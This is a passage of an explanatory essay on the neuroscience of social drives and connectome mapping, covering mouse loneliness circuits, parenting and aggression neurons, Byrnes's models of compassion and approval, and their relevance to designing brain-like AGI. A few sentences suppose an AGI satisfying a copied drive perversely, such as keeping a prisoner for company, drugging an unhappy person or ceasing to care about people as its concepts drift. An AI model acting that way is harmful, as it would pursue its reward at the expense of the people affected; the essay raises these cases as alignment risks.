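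For a mouse, a simple bodily cue can thus substitute for company, and the circuit doesn't need a learned concept of "sister". This should make such circuits easier to write as code. But a machine with an exact copy of this drive might satisfy it with some equivalent of a fur-lined tunnel instead of company, just as it might silence a baby's cry without helping the baby.

### The circuit as a set-point rule

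A thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature falls below a set point. The mouse circuit resembles one whose set point is a certain amount of contact. An engineer might represent the need for company as a number *n* between 0, when the mouse is satisfied, and 1. With time in hours, a simple rule would be

alone: d*n*/d*t* = (1 − *n*)/36

in contact: d*n*/d*t* = −*n*/0.25

A mouse's need for contact, starting at 0, rises to 0.49 after one day alone and 0.96 after five, so it climbs quickly and then levels off. An hour of contact lowers it to 0.02. The time constants, 36 hours for the rise and 15 minutes for the fall, are guesses that fit the leveling off and the one-hour recovery, and an engineer would want to measure them.

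Even this rule requires something missing from the circuit, a way to store the need for contact. The need can't simply be the current firing of the isolation neurons, because they go quiet promptly at a reunion while the mouse continues to seek contact for many minutes. The stimulation experiments also support a separate store, since activating isolation neurons before a meeting still had an effect after the light was off. Liu and colleagues suggest that oxytocin or changes in synaptic strength might store the need, but they haven't established which.

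The rule also needs a reward *r*, and at least two formulas fit the experiments. The penalty could be proportional to the need, so that *r* = −*n*. Or reward could depend on the change in need, so that a mouse loses reward while *n* rises and gains it while *n* falls. Both formulas make isolation unpleasant and reunion pleasant, and both would lead a mouse to avoid a chamber where light activates its isolation neurons. They differ for a mouse that has been alone for a week. Its need is at its maximum but has stopped rising, so it gets the largest penalty under the first formula and none under the second. An AGI built with the second formula could therefore stop minding isolation once it had been alone long enough.

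Engineers would also have to know how much different kinds of touch count, how the need for company competes with hunger or fear, and why a familiar cagemate affects these neurons more than a stranger does. They could then write this drive in a few lines of code. The drive would make an agent want company but would not make it care about its companion's welfare, so the agent could satisfy the drive by keeping a prisoner.

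### Parenting, aggression and mating

Drives to care for others are closer to what designers of a social-instinct AGI want. In 2014 Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in the medial preoptic area that make the signaling molecule galanin and are active when mice care for pups. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but when the researchers switched on these neurons, the males stopped attacking and groomed the pups. Destroying the neurons seriously impaired parenting in both sexes.

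Four years later the same laboratory found that different groups of galanin neurons control different parts of parenting. Stimulating the group that projects to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that controls many instinctive actions, increased grooming. Stimulating the group that projects to the ventral tegmental area made mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups. Stimulating another group reduced interest in other adults. An engineer could therefore write separate code for the motivation to reach a pup and the act of grooming it. The experiments don't show that a mouse parent wants its pups to be well.

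Another part of the hypothalamus, the ventromedial hypothalamus, helps control aggression. In 2011, David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found that silencing neurons there reduced fighting in male mice, while activating them made the mice attack females, castrated males and even an inflated glove. The attacks on the glove suggest that a strong enough innate signal can trigger an attack on almost anything.

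The team later asked how a mouse stays angry after the provocation has ended. They recorded many of these neurons at once and fitted a mathematical model to their combined activity. Most patterns of activity faded quickly, but one faded so slowly that it could store the effect of earlier events. A system with a line of states where activity tends to stay, and to which it returns from other states, is called a line attractor. If *x* is the position along the line, a simplified description is

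d*x*/d*t* = −*x*/*τ* + input

where *τ* sets how long the activity lasts. With a *τ* of 100 seconds, 74 percent of *x* remains half a minute after the input stops. With a *τ* of 1 second, practically none remains. Several small provocations can thus add up if *τ* is long. In the 2023 study, more aggressive mice tended to have a longer *τ*.

The model could have fit the recordings well without describing the mechanism, so in 2024 the laboratory tested it by using patterned light to activate a handful of individually chosen neurons while mice watched others fight. When the researchers pushed activity along the predicted line, the change persisted, and repeated pulses added up. Activity pushed off the line soon returned to it. This is unusually good evidence about what a hypothalamic circuit computes, and the model gives programmers an equation. A similar mechanism might help store the need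 for company, although that need builds up over days.

Asterisk also cites work from Anderson's laboratory on a mating circuit in other hypothalamic neurons, which combines the animal's drive with social contact. Leaving out aggression circuits might change how parenting circuits work, because the two interact. For example, the galanin neurons that stopped males from attacking pups also reduced fights between males.

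### Voles that bond without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs. For decades researchers thought oxytocin was essential to this, because drugs that block its receptor had prevented voles from bonding. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptors, then gave each one a choice between its partner and a stranger. Both males and females preferred their partners about as much as normal voles did. The females could also give birth and nurse, though less successfully than normal mothers.

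As with the hunger neurons, the voles' brains may have compensated during development. The drugs might also have affected other receptors, such as those for the closely related hormone vasopressin. Later work from Annaliese Beery's laboratory found that voles without the receptor took longer to form friendships, so oxytocin seems to contribute to attachment even if a pair can bond without it.

This matters for the mouse experiments because Liu and colleagues also used a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor and found that it weakened the rebound. Their conclusion is better supported than the older vole work because directly controlling the oxytocin neurons had effects in the same direction. But a mouse born without the receptor might still become lonely. Engineers should therefore be wary of equating a drive with one molecule. If several mechanisms can support a pair bond, engineers need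 to identify what those mechanisms jointly compute.

### Atlases of cell types

A cell atlas, which sorts cells by the genes they use, gives a rough idea of how many circuits remain to be studied, which experiments on one circuit at a time can't show. Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and their colleagues published an atlas of the whole mouse brain in 2023 and found that a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but less variety. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Chen and Macosko argue that this pattern reflects the division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. On this view, a learning system can grow by repeating similar modules, whereas a system of innate rules needs many specialized parts.

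The finding fits Byrnes's theory well but doesn't confirm it. Many of those specialized cells regulate breathing, blood pressure, hormones and other functions unrelated to rewards or social life. The number of types also depends on how finely researchers divide them. A cortex with innate modules could still have relatively few cell types if the modules differed in their connections.

In 2025 John Tadross and colleagues published an atlas of the adult human hypothalamus, based on more than 400,000 cells that they sorted into about 450 types. Researchers can use it to look for human counterparts of the mouse's isolation or galanin neurons, since these have known genetic markers. Tadross and colleagues found broad similarities between the species, but also differences in which cells carry important receptors. *Transcriptional conservation and evolutionary divergence of cell types across mammalian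 hypothalamus development* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports both conserved and divergent features. A human cell with the same markers as a mouse isolation neuron would be a good place to start looking for a similar drive, but its presence alone wouldn't show that it makes people lonely.

### Wiring maps and what they cost

A connectome maps every neuron in a piece of tissue and every synapse between them. The largest complete ones come from fruit flies. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026) describes a map of a male's brain and nerve cord with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. About 95 percent of the brain's cells are common to both sexes, and differences in the other 5 percent may account for behaviors such as courtship in males and egg laying in females. This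 is a useful precedent for finding social drives because comparing two similar brains narrows the search to a small part of the wiring.

Mammals are much harder to map. The largest detailed wiring map of a mammal's brain by 2025 covered a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that volume. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts these estimates for mapping one with electron microscopes from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity:

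| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | $300 million |
| Aligning images and tracing cells by computer | 2 years | $800 million |
| Proofreading by people | 7 to 15 years | $7 billion to $21 billion |

Proofreaders correct places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two into one. Wellcome estimates that proofreading one mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years.

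Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, a nonprofit that wants to make most of this proofreading unnecessary. Its method, PRISM, gives each neuron a random combination of proteins as a barcode. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. If two pieces of a broken trace have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron. The researchers also swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve fine details. Payne expects costs to fall at least a hundredfold and predicted in December 2024 that a whole mouse connectome could be ready in five years. That would require the mapped volume to grow about tenfold every year.

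Government-funded projects are working toward smaller goals. NIH's *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics* (2024) describes a Harvard project that aims to image 10 cubic millimeters, a fiftieth of the mouse brain. That is roughly the volume of a mouse's hypothalamus, but the team chose the hippocampal region, which is important for memory. An Allen Institute project that runs until August 2028 is developing methods for a whole mouse brain. Congress cut the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, which funds both projects, in 2024 and again in 2025.

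Some researchers now prefer to map more brains in less detail, or only the parts they need. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for an earlier fly connectome, wants to run small comparative projects for other scientists instead of attempting another very large one. Comparing the same hypothalamic region in two species would suit this approach, and could be useful long before anyone maps a whole mouse brain.

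### Marblestone's case for a large project

Adam Marblestone, who wrote the *Asterisk* essay, is a former DeepMind researcher who heads Convergent Research, which sets up nonprofits such as E11 Bio. He and Payne propose a larger plan in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They ask Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five animals chosen for their contrasting social instincts: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in colonies where most members don't breed. The first mouse map would be ready after two years, and researchers would then label the reward circuits and look for similarities and differences in wiring between the species.

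The plan's estimate of about $30 million for one brain depends on methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mammal brain. The proposal also comes from people whose organizations would benefit from the funding. But even at ten times the cost, the project would be cheap compared with what companies spend on AI.

Marblestone gave his scientific reasons in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Neuroscientists still don't know basic facts such as how many kinds of reward signal the steering circuitry sends, or whether different parts of the cortex receive different ones. Running a separate experiment for each question takes a very long time, whereas a connectome would answer many at once. *Asterisk* gives the example of flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to separate compartments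 of a learning center. A mammal might likewise have many training signals instead of a single reward.

Patel objected that researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network and still can't explain how it thinks. Marblestone replied that researchers can describe the network's architecture, its learning rule and what it was trained to do, and that he wants the same kind of description of the brain. He doesn't need to know which neurons represent the Golden Gate Bridge. His answer works best for the Steering Subsystem, because its mostly innate circuits should be much the same in every member of a species.

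Marblestone estimates that mapping a mouse brain, a human Steering Subsystem and the brains of several other mammals would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars in total. The human part would probably account for most of that. The human hypothalamus and brainstem have a volume of roughly 35 cubic centimeters, about 70 times that of a mouse brain, so at $30 million per mouse brain, mapping them would cost about $2 billion. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told Zimmer (2025) that mapping a whole human brain, which is about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, is not currently possible.

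The schedule may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Marblestone said his plan would make little difference if AI transformed the world within a few years, and that he was thinking of closer to ten years. But AI could also shorten the work. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the progress in mapping brains from here. Since proofreading is the largest expense, better software could reduce the cost more than better microscopes would.

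### From mouse circuits to human drives

There is some evidence that loneliness works similarly in people. In 2020 Livia Tomova and colleagues kept 40 volunteers alone for ten hours and, on another day, had them fast for ten hours. After isolation, part of the midbrain responded more strongly to pictures of people enjoying each other's company, much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting. But a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, and most of the experiments that identified the mouse circuits would be unethical in people. Researchers don't even have a clear animal equivalent for guilt or the wish to be admired by strangers. Studies of voles or mole-rats could help explain attachment and cooperation without revealing what is special about human concern for strangers.

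People can also feel less lonely after a letter or a phone call, neither of which involves touch. A learned understanding of who wrote the letter must somehow influence the innate circuit. Liu and colleagues found twelve regions that send signals to the isolation neurons, including part of the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, so a route for learned information exists, but their experiments don't show what information it carries. Songbirds provide a closer example of a reward that depends on learning. As *Asterisk* explains, a young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely its own notes match that memory. The signal changes when the bird sings to a potential mate. However, a bird's memory of a song is far simpler than a person's idea of a friend, and how innate circuits could respond to such ideas is a question for theoretical models.

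A complete map would not settle that question either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet they still can't predict all of its behavior. One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, or in some cases whether a connection excites or inhibits. Another is that neurons also release signaling molecules that act on cells they have no synapse with. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one by one in a 2023 study, the signals often spread differently than they would have predicted from the wiring. Wiring could be an especially poor guide to the hypothalamus, which uses many of these signaling molecules, including oxytocin and galanin.

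PRISM should help, because it can label molecules and cell types along with the wiring. Some researchers already fit artificial networks to connectomes to estimate the missing values. Marblestone acknowledges that even a map with molecular labels doesn't include synapse strengths, and wants to combine it with recordings of neural activity. Such a map could show every input to the mouse's isolation neurons and might reveal where its brain stores the need for company. To choose between the two reward formulas, researchers would still have to leave a mouse alone for a week and test whether isolation has stopped bothering it.

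## Theoretical models of how human social instincts work

Suppose an acquaintance named Rita makes a political remark that implies she thinks the listener is stupid, and the listener feels stung. Byrnes attributes the sting to an innate circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that makes people want others to like and admire them. But to notice the insult, the listener has to know English, follow politics and understand what Rita is implying. The cortex learns all this after birth, so the genome could not have specified in advance which neurons would represent the remark and connected them to the circuit.

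The genome can influence which parts of the cortex process sound or vision, but this is too coarse to help. The same parts process the news that Xiu finds someone cute and the news that Fang does, though one may be thrilling and the other awkward. Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates when its output was right. Any theory that places social instincts in the hypothalamus and brainstem has to solve this symbol grounding problem.

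### Thought Assessors

Byrnes's solution starts with crude innate detectors. When something skitters like a spider, a visual area in the brainstem triggers a jolt of arousal and sends a training signal to a Thought Assessor, a group of neurons (probably in the amygdala or a nearby part of the striatum) that receives input from the cortex. The Thought Assessor adjusts its connections so that its output will match the training signal the next time the same concepts are active. That output returns to the Steering Subsystem along a route that the genome specifies, so innate circuitry can respond to it no matter how the cortex represents spiders.

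A simple learning rule shows how this works. Let *x* be 1 when a concept is active in the cortex and 0 when it isn't, *w* the strength of its connection to the Thought Assessor, and *s* the training signal. If only one concept matters, the output is *w* × *x*, and after each moment the connection changes by

Δ*w* = *η* × (*s* − *w* × *x*) × *x*

where *η* is the learning rate. With *η* at 0.5 and *w* starting at 0, three sightings of a spider raise *w* to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. If a friend now says that there is a spider on the person's back, the concept becomes active and the output is 0.875. The person shudders without having seen anything.

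The same rule could undo this learning. The brainstem detected no spider during the friend's warning, so *s* was 0 and the connection would fall by half. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem prevents this by setting the learning rate to zero unless the person is paying attention to what they see. He also proposes that it draws attention to the spider when the detector fires, so that the Thought Assessor doesn't link the jolt to whatever the person was daydreaming about.

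Experiments on fear support the basic idea. After a tone has preceded a shock a few times, a rat freezes at the tone alone, and this learning depends on the amygdala. Extending the idea from tones to insults is conjecture. How the brain controls the learning rate is also conjecture, and Byrnes mentions several possible brain chemicals without choosing one. He would be wrong about a particular reaction if researchers silenced the innate detector for it from birth and the animal still learned to react as usual.

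### Filial imprinting

Imprinting in geese shows how a Thought Assessor could produce a social attachment. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees, and from then on follows that object. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes.

In Byrnes's model, the gosling has a Thought Assessor for "mother" whose inputs are mainly visual. During the critical period, the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) sends a training signal whenever it detects something roughly mother-like, though it can't distinguish a goose from a boot. Each signal makes the Thought Assessor strengthen its connections from whatever the gosling is seeing. When the critical period ends, the learning rate drops permanently to zero. From then on, the Thought Assessor's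 output is high whenever the gosling sees that particular object. Innate circuitry turns this output into a reward, so the gosling learns to stay close to its mother and to find its way back to her.

The behavior is well documented, but Byrnes offers the circuit as an exercise and admits that he hasn't read the literature deeply. Some findings fit his model. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn's laboratory at Cambridge found that damage to one part of a chick's forebrain impaired its learned preference for a particular object but not its unlearned attraction to hen-like shapes, as one would expect if the two depend on separate systems. Other findings would require changes to the model. Young birds that have to run harder to keep up with an object imprint on it more strongly, so effort must somehow affect the learning. Chicks reared in the dark can imprint later than usual, which suggests that experience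 helps to close the critical period.

Permanently freezing the Thought Assessor is also a problem if the cortex keeps learning, because the patterns that represent the mother may change and fit the old connections less and less well. One reader suggested that the Thought Assessor might keep updating whenever it was already confident that it had detected the mother, which would also let it learn her voice and smell. Byrnes replied that this might work, but that the Thought Assessor might instead gradually come to respond to meaningless patterns, because no independent signal would correct it. The mismatch between patterns and connections could be worse in an AGI whose concepts changed quickly, since its concept of a person might stop matching the connections that made it care about people.

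Learned predictions might also cancel an innate reaction. Byrnes suggests that a young child's brainstem responds to a nearby adult with fear unless the Thought Assessors predict comfort. When a stranger plays nicely with the child for an hour, the Thought Assessors learn to predict comfort around that person, and the child is calmer at the next visit. But another reader pointed out that people are harder to predict than rocks, so a child might learn to be wary of them without any special circuit.

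### Laughter

Byrnes's simplest proposal about people is in *A Theory of Laughter* (2023). He accepts an old idea that laughter is a play signal, like a dog's play bow. Young animals that play-fight get practice for real fights, and the signal makes it less likely that a play-fight will turn into a real one. He then guesses at the rule that produces it: an animal laughs when its innate circuitry has some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety. If *D* is the danger signal, *S* the safety signal, and *t* the smallest amount of danger that counts, the animal laughs when

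*t* < *D* < *S*

Laughter therefore requires a moderate amount of danger, and a dull conversation has too little. A friend's tickling is fun until the fingers reach the neck, when *D* rises above *S* and the person pushes the hand away. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them. In a joke, one thought may be alarming and the next reassuring. Thoughts can change several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so arousal from the alarming thought overlaps with the reassurance.

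Rats make ultrasonic chirps when they play and when people tickle them. Rats without a cortex play much as other rats do, so circuitry below the cortex seems to be enough for play, though Byrnes found no direct measurements of whether they chirp. In one study, destroying the parvafox nucleus, a small cell group in the hypothalamus, reduced chirping more than tenfold. Other experiments link these cells to defense, so perhaps they only supply the danger signal. Byrnes couldn't identify the cells that apply the rule. He suggests looking for them by tracing connections backward from the part of the periaqueductal gray that a 2023 study linked to laughter. If the cells that drive this area received no danger signal, or fired just as readily without one, the rule would be wrong.

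Everyday observations are a weaker test. The psychologist Robert Provine found that people laughed 30 times less often when they were alone, and Byrnes at first included a third condition for laughter, that the person be in a social situation. He dropped it in December 2024, partly because an autistic reader said it didn't match their experience. A commenter on *A Theory of Laughter* objected that they find jokes by looking for tension between two interpretations, without tracking danger or safety. Byrnes concedes that critics could accuse him of making the theory unfalsifiable, since "danger" and "safety" are only rough names for signals he can't specify in detail.

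### How innate circuitry could detect someone else's feelings

Compassion, unlike laughter, depends on what someone else feels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how innate circuitry could get this information. Suppose a woman sees a man get punched in the stomach. Her cortex represents "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" with different but overlapping patterns. A Thought Assessor that has learned to predict a cringe when she is punched therefore also responds, weakly, when she sees him punched. Byrnes calls this response a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second and need not involve concern for the victim.

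The response is useful only if innate circuitry can distinguish it from a prediction about the man's own body. Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person switch on a signal that means "thinking of another person", and that this signal also briefly turns attention away from the body's own sensations.

He gives the example of a tyrannical boss named Zoe. One of her employees has a Thought Assessor that predicts arousal from what the employee sees, and it has learned that Zoe's visits are stressful. A second Thought Assessor predicts arousal from how the employee's cortex represents bodily feelings. It learned only while she was attending to her own body, so its output just means "tension". When she looks up at Zoe, her attention briefly leaves her own body, and her cortex represents the feelings that Zoe seems to have. Because the "thinking of another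 person" signal is on, innate circuitry can treat the second assessor's output as information about Zoe.

The evidence for these parts is uneven. Nearly all animals react in special ways to members of their own species, so they must have some innate way of detecting them. The brief loss of attention to one's own body is a conjecture, and the other parts depend on it. Introspection can't confirm it, because people rarely notice such short gaps, but brain recordings might refute it by showing that the cortex tracks the body's signals without interruption while someone makes eye contact.

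The model also implies that social instincts respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The Steering Subsystem has innate signals for arousal and pain but none for saxophones, so knowing that Zoe is looking at a saxophone could not directly trigger a social instinct. A clear case of an instinct responding directly to what someone else sees or thinks would be evidence against the model.

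### A circuit for compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

From these parts Byrnes builds what he calls the compassion/spite circuit. In simplified form, the reward it produces is

*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*

where *p* is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is the momentary arousal that the person causes, which reflects how much is at stake. Suppose that someone's neighbor and boss are equally friendly, with *f* at 0.5, and both look miserable, with *p* at −0.8. If *a* is 0.5 for the neighbor and 1 for the boss, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.4. The boss's misery is more upsetting because the boss matters more. If the boss were an enemy, with *f* at −0.5, the same misery would bring a reward of 0.4.

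The circuit could also explain why Rita's remark hurts. A person's signal for "thinking of another person" is strongest when someone makes eye contact with them, turns to face them or calls out to them, and that someone is usually thinking about them at the time. A circuit that rewards people for others' pleasure will therefore often reward them for pleasure that others take in them. Byrnes had expected the wish for approval to need its own circuit, and he counts the model's use of a single circuit in its favor, though he acknowledges that evolution might equally well have built several.

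He also uses it to explain why some people crave approval more than they feel compassion. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will learn mostly from moments when others are thinking about them. He predicts that thrill-seekers and other people with generally low arousal will tend to be like this, but hasn't checked. A parallel circuit that responds to other people's fear could produce a drive for dominance.

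As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons for friend and enemy. He guesses that they are two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, like the neurons for hunger and fullness. He also doesn't explain how the brain sets *f*, beyond suggesting that people become friends in this sense when good things happen around them. This is a large gap, because *f* determines whether the circuit produces kindness or cruelty.

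Some animal evidence is consistent with the circuit. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and they will free a trapped companion, but only if they feel friendly toward it. Byrnes points out that this doesn't require empathetic simulation, because a happy rat might make a particular squeak that other rats find rewarding. He found no evidence that rats go out of their way to spite a rival, so they may have only half the circuit or none of it.

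### Sympathy and approval in everyday life

*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

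Sympathy Reward makes people want to help a suffering friend, but under the formula they can also stop the unpleasant feeling in other ways. They can look away. They can stop seeing the sufferer as a person, so that the circuit never switches on. They can come to regard the sufferer as unimportant, which lowers *a*, or as an enemy, which reverses *f*. Or they can persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine, which raises *p*. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and he uses this to explain dehumanization and compassion fatigue. A machine with the same drive would have the same incentives. Sympathy Reward can also attach to things without feelings, such as teddy bears, and it gives people some motive to drug an unhappy friend against her wishes.

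Approval Reward usually opposes such interference, since the friend would object. *Social drives 2* (2025) traces many behaviors to it, including seeking credit and prestige, avoiding blame and obeying norms. Thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds because only the seventeen-year-olds' approval feels important. Thought Assessors also let people feel a little of this reward just by imagining someone's approval. Byrnes suspects that people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day and that pride comes from it. The reward could also make people reluctant to break a rule even when they know nobody will find out, because the situation still resembles ones in which they were caught. He grants that this effect may be small.

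Byrnes explains sociopathy with the same formula. If a person's arousal is unusually low, *a* is close to zero, and all four social rewards shrink while hunger and other drives keep their normal strength. Some research links sociopathy with low arousal, but the multiplication is his own hypothesis.

### Whether behavior could refute the model

Readers have suggested counterexamples, such as pitying a wounded enemy, envying a friend's success or feeling guilty about something nobody will discover. Byrnes replies that envy is frustrated craving, not a social drive, and that the same person can seem like a friend one second and an enemy the next, depending on what one notices about them. On his account, *f* changes sign mid-sentence when someone calls Genghis Khan a mass killer and a talented leader.

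Another reader asked why people punish harmless offenses, such as bad clothes. Approval Reward could sustain such punishment once everyone knew that it signaled good taste, but couldn't start it. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at those who thwart them, as when one sister wants pizza and the other insists on sushi. Others then learn that anger shows what a person values, so Carol can impress Doris by getting angry at someone who breaks a rule that Doris cares about. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes hadn't worked out how being thwarted by someone turns that person into an enemy.

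Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make the model hard to test. If *f* can change within a second and nobody can measure it, the model can fit almost any mixture of feelings. A reader proposed recording volunteers' brow and cheek muscles while they read alternating prompts about a rival's good and bad qualities. If friend and enemy neurons inhibit each other, signs of liking and hostility should rarely appear together. Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth doing, because volunteers' thoughts wander, expressions are an indirect measure, and he could easily explain either result.

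The remaining option is to study the neurons themselves. Byrnes suggests finding an innate face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each target as a candidate for the "thinking of another person" signal. If a detailed map of the human hypothalamus and brainstem showed no cells that receive both this signal and learned predictions about feelings, that would be strong evidence against the compassion/spite circuit. In May 2026 he released a third version of the theory as a 26-page preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which still describes it as a sketch.

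### Empathy without a special circuit

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no dedicated mechanism. In his account, a brain learns to predict how good or bad a situation will feel, and these predictions generalize to similar situations. Another person's pain resembles one's own, so it will feel bad too, whether or not evolution favored empathy. If he is right, a brain-like AGI might acquire some empathy just by learning from reward.

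Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to attach different feelings to similar things, as people do with tofu and feta. Suppose a man's own injuries have trained a connection of 0.8 between the concept of injury and a painful reward. When he sees a stranger get hurt, he feels a pang, but no actual pain follows. Under the learning rule above, with the learning rate still at 0.5, his brain will learn to treat other people's injuries as a separate case, and the pang will fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as the experience repeats. Empathy lasts only if something stops this learning or supplies a new reward, as the proposed circuit does.

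Byrnes's argument is strong for an agent that learns continually and gains nothing from others' welfare. It is weaker for a child, who may find that other people's moods affect how they treat her. Millidge's view is also still relevant to the start of an AGI's training, before it has learned the distinction.

### Innate content in the cortex

Cosmides, Tooby and others hold that the cortex has innate modules. Norms are a good test case for this view because Byrnes instead derives norm-following from a general wish for approval. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a view shared by many philosophers and psychologists, that humans have dedicated machinery for norms. This machinery learns the rules of the surrounding group, motivates people to follow them and makes them punish those who don't. It seems to work quickly and automatically. It would easily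 explain why people enforce rules even when breaking them harms no one, whereas Byrnes needs his two-step account to explain this.

Cecilia Heyes, an Oxford psychologist, disagrees. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she argues that genes supply only general mechanisms, which serve many functions in many species, and that children build the specialized ones through social interaction. Her theory is compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch, but it gives culture a larger role.

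Byrnes objects to innate modules mainly because he can't see how a genome could specify them. He compares the genome to the code of an untrained image classifier. A programmer couldn't edit that code so that the classifier, after training on pictures nobody has chosen yet, is confused about the tires of one model of car, because the code never refers to tires. For the same reason, Byrnes rejects the popular idea that evolution built people to deceive themselves about specific motives.

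The comparison is persuasive for concepts as specific as tires, but it doesn't rule out more general innate content, such as connections between regions or a readiness to learn certain patterns. The evidence from face recognition is mixed. In 2017 Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective patches in their visual cortex, so these patches need experience to develop. But in 2020 researchers at MIT found that people blind from birth had face-selective responses in roughly the usual part of the cortex when they felt 3D-printed faces. Something other than visual experience must therefore influence where face recognition develops. If similar biases help the cortex learn about intentions or alliances, engineers will need to copy them along with the reward function.

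### Simulated evolution as a test

Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure is innate, while empiricists hold that general-purpose learning produces most of it. *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer, 2026) proposes using evolution to decide between the two positions. Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, argues that the success of ordinary neural networks is poor evidence for empiricism, because engineers start them with random connections and a human-written learning rule, which settles the outcome in advance.

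In his alternative, a genotype *φ* sets both a network's starting connections and its learning rule, and both can evolve. He imagines birds that must learn to recognize predators, which differ from one generation to the next. During childhood a bird faces *N* attacks. If it misidentifies the predator, it dies with probability *ε*. If *fₙ* is its chance of a mistake at attack *n*, the logarithm of its fitness *F* is

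log *F* = Σ log(1 − *ε* × *fₙ*)

where the sum runs over all *N* attacks. With *ε* at 10 percent, a slow learner that makes 20 mistakes has a 12 percent chance of surviving childhood, while a fast learner that makes 5 has a 59 percent chance. They may be equally skilled as adults, but selection strongly favors the fast one.

Grimmer then shows that, under simplifying assumptions such as asexual reproduction and small genetic variation, the average genotype of a lineage changes by

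Δ*φ* = *σ*² × ∇log *F* + noise

where *σ*² is the genetic variance and ∇log *F* is the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Researchers could therefore simulate selection with meta-gradients and wouldn't need to run a whole population. The gradient also splits into two sums, one for changes to the starting connections and one for changes to the learning rule, so they could see which of the two evolution was using.

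The split doesn't correspond exactly to nativism and empiricism. Evolved starting connections might contain innate content, such as the ability to detect edges or distinguish threats in the sky from threats in the water. But a learning rule can carry innate content too, for example by making some connections hard to change. Only improvements that help with many kinds of task would support empiricism. Grimmer also keeps the network's overall architecture fixed, and an architecture can contain built-in assumptions, as image-recognition networks do when they treat an object the same way wherever it appears.

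Grimmer derives the framework mathematically and leaves the simulations to future work. His birds live in a flock, but each one's survival depends only on its own guesses, so selection wouldn't favor social instincts. To test Byrnes's theory, researchers would have to add companions whose behavior affects fitness, and give each bird both a small innate circuit that supplies rewards and a larger network that learns. They could then see whether the birds' reactions to each other evolved in the innate circuit, in the larger network's starting connections, or in both. The result would depend on the simulated world and on how hard the designers had made it to store innate content in the larger network. Researchers would need to know how hard it is to store such content in a real cortex before using the result as evidence about people.

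## Why proponents of brain-like AGI safety favor reverse-engineering

Byrnes has thought since at least 2020 that working out how human drives function is a better bet than evolving new ones, although his theory of compassion is still a sketch and nobody has found most of the cells it requires. That year, a reader of his early essays argued that human morals came from selfish genes, so re-creating them in a simulation through an evolution-like process would reproduce the bad along with the good. Byrnes replied that he didn't expect anyone to run such a process. In his view, people are very good at finding an algorithm once they know its inputs and desired outputs, whereas an evolutionary search over learning algorithms takes far too much computation and has little precedent. He expected engineers to write the brain's learning algorithms as code, and to do the same for social instincts if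 they ever gave an AGI any.

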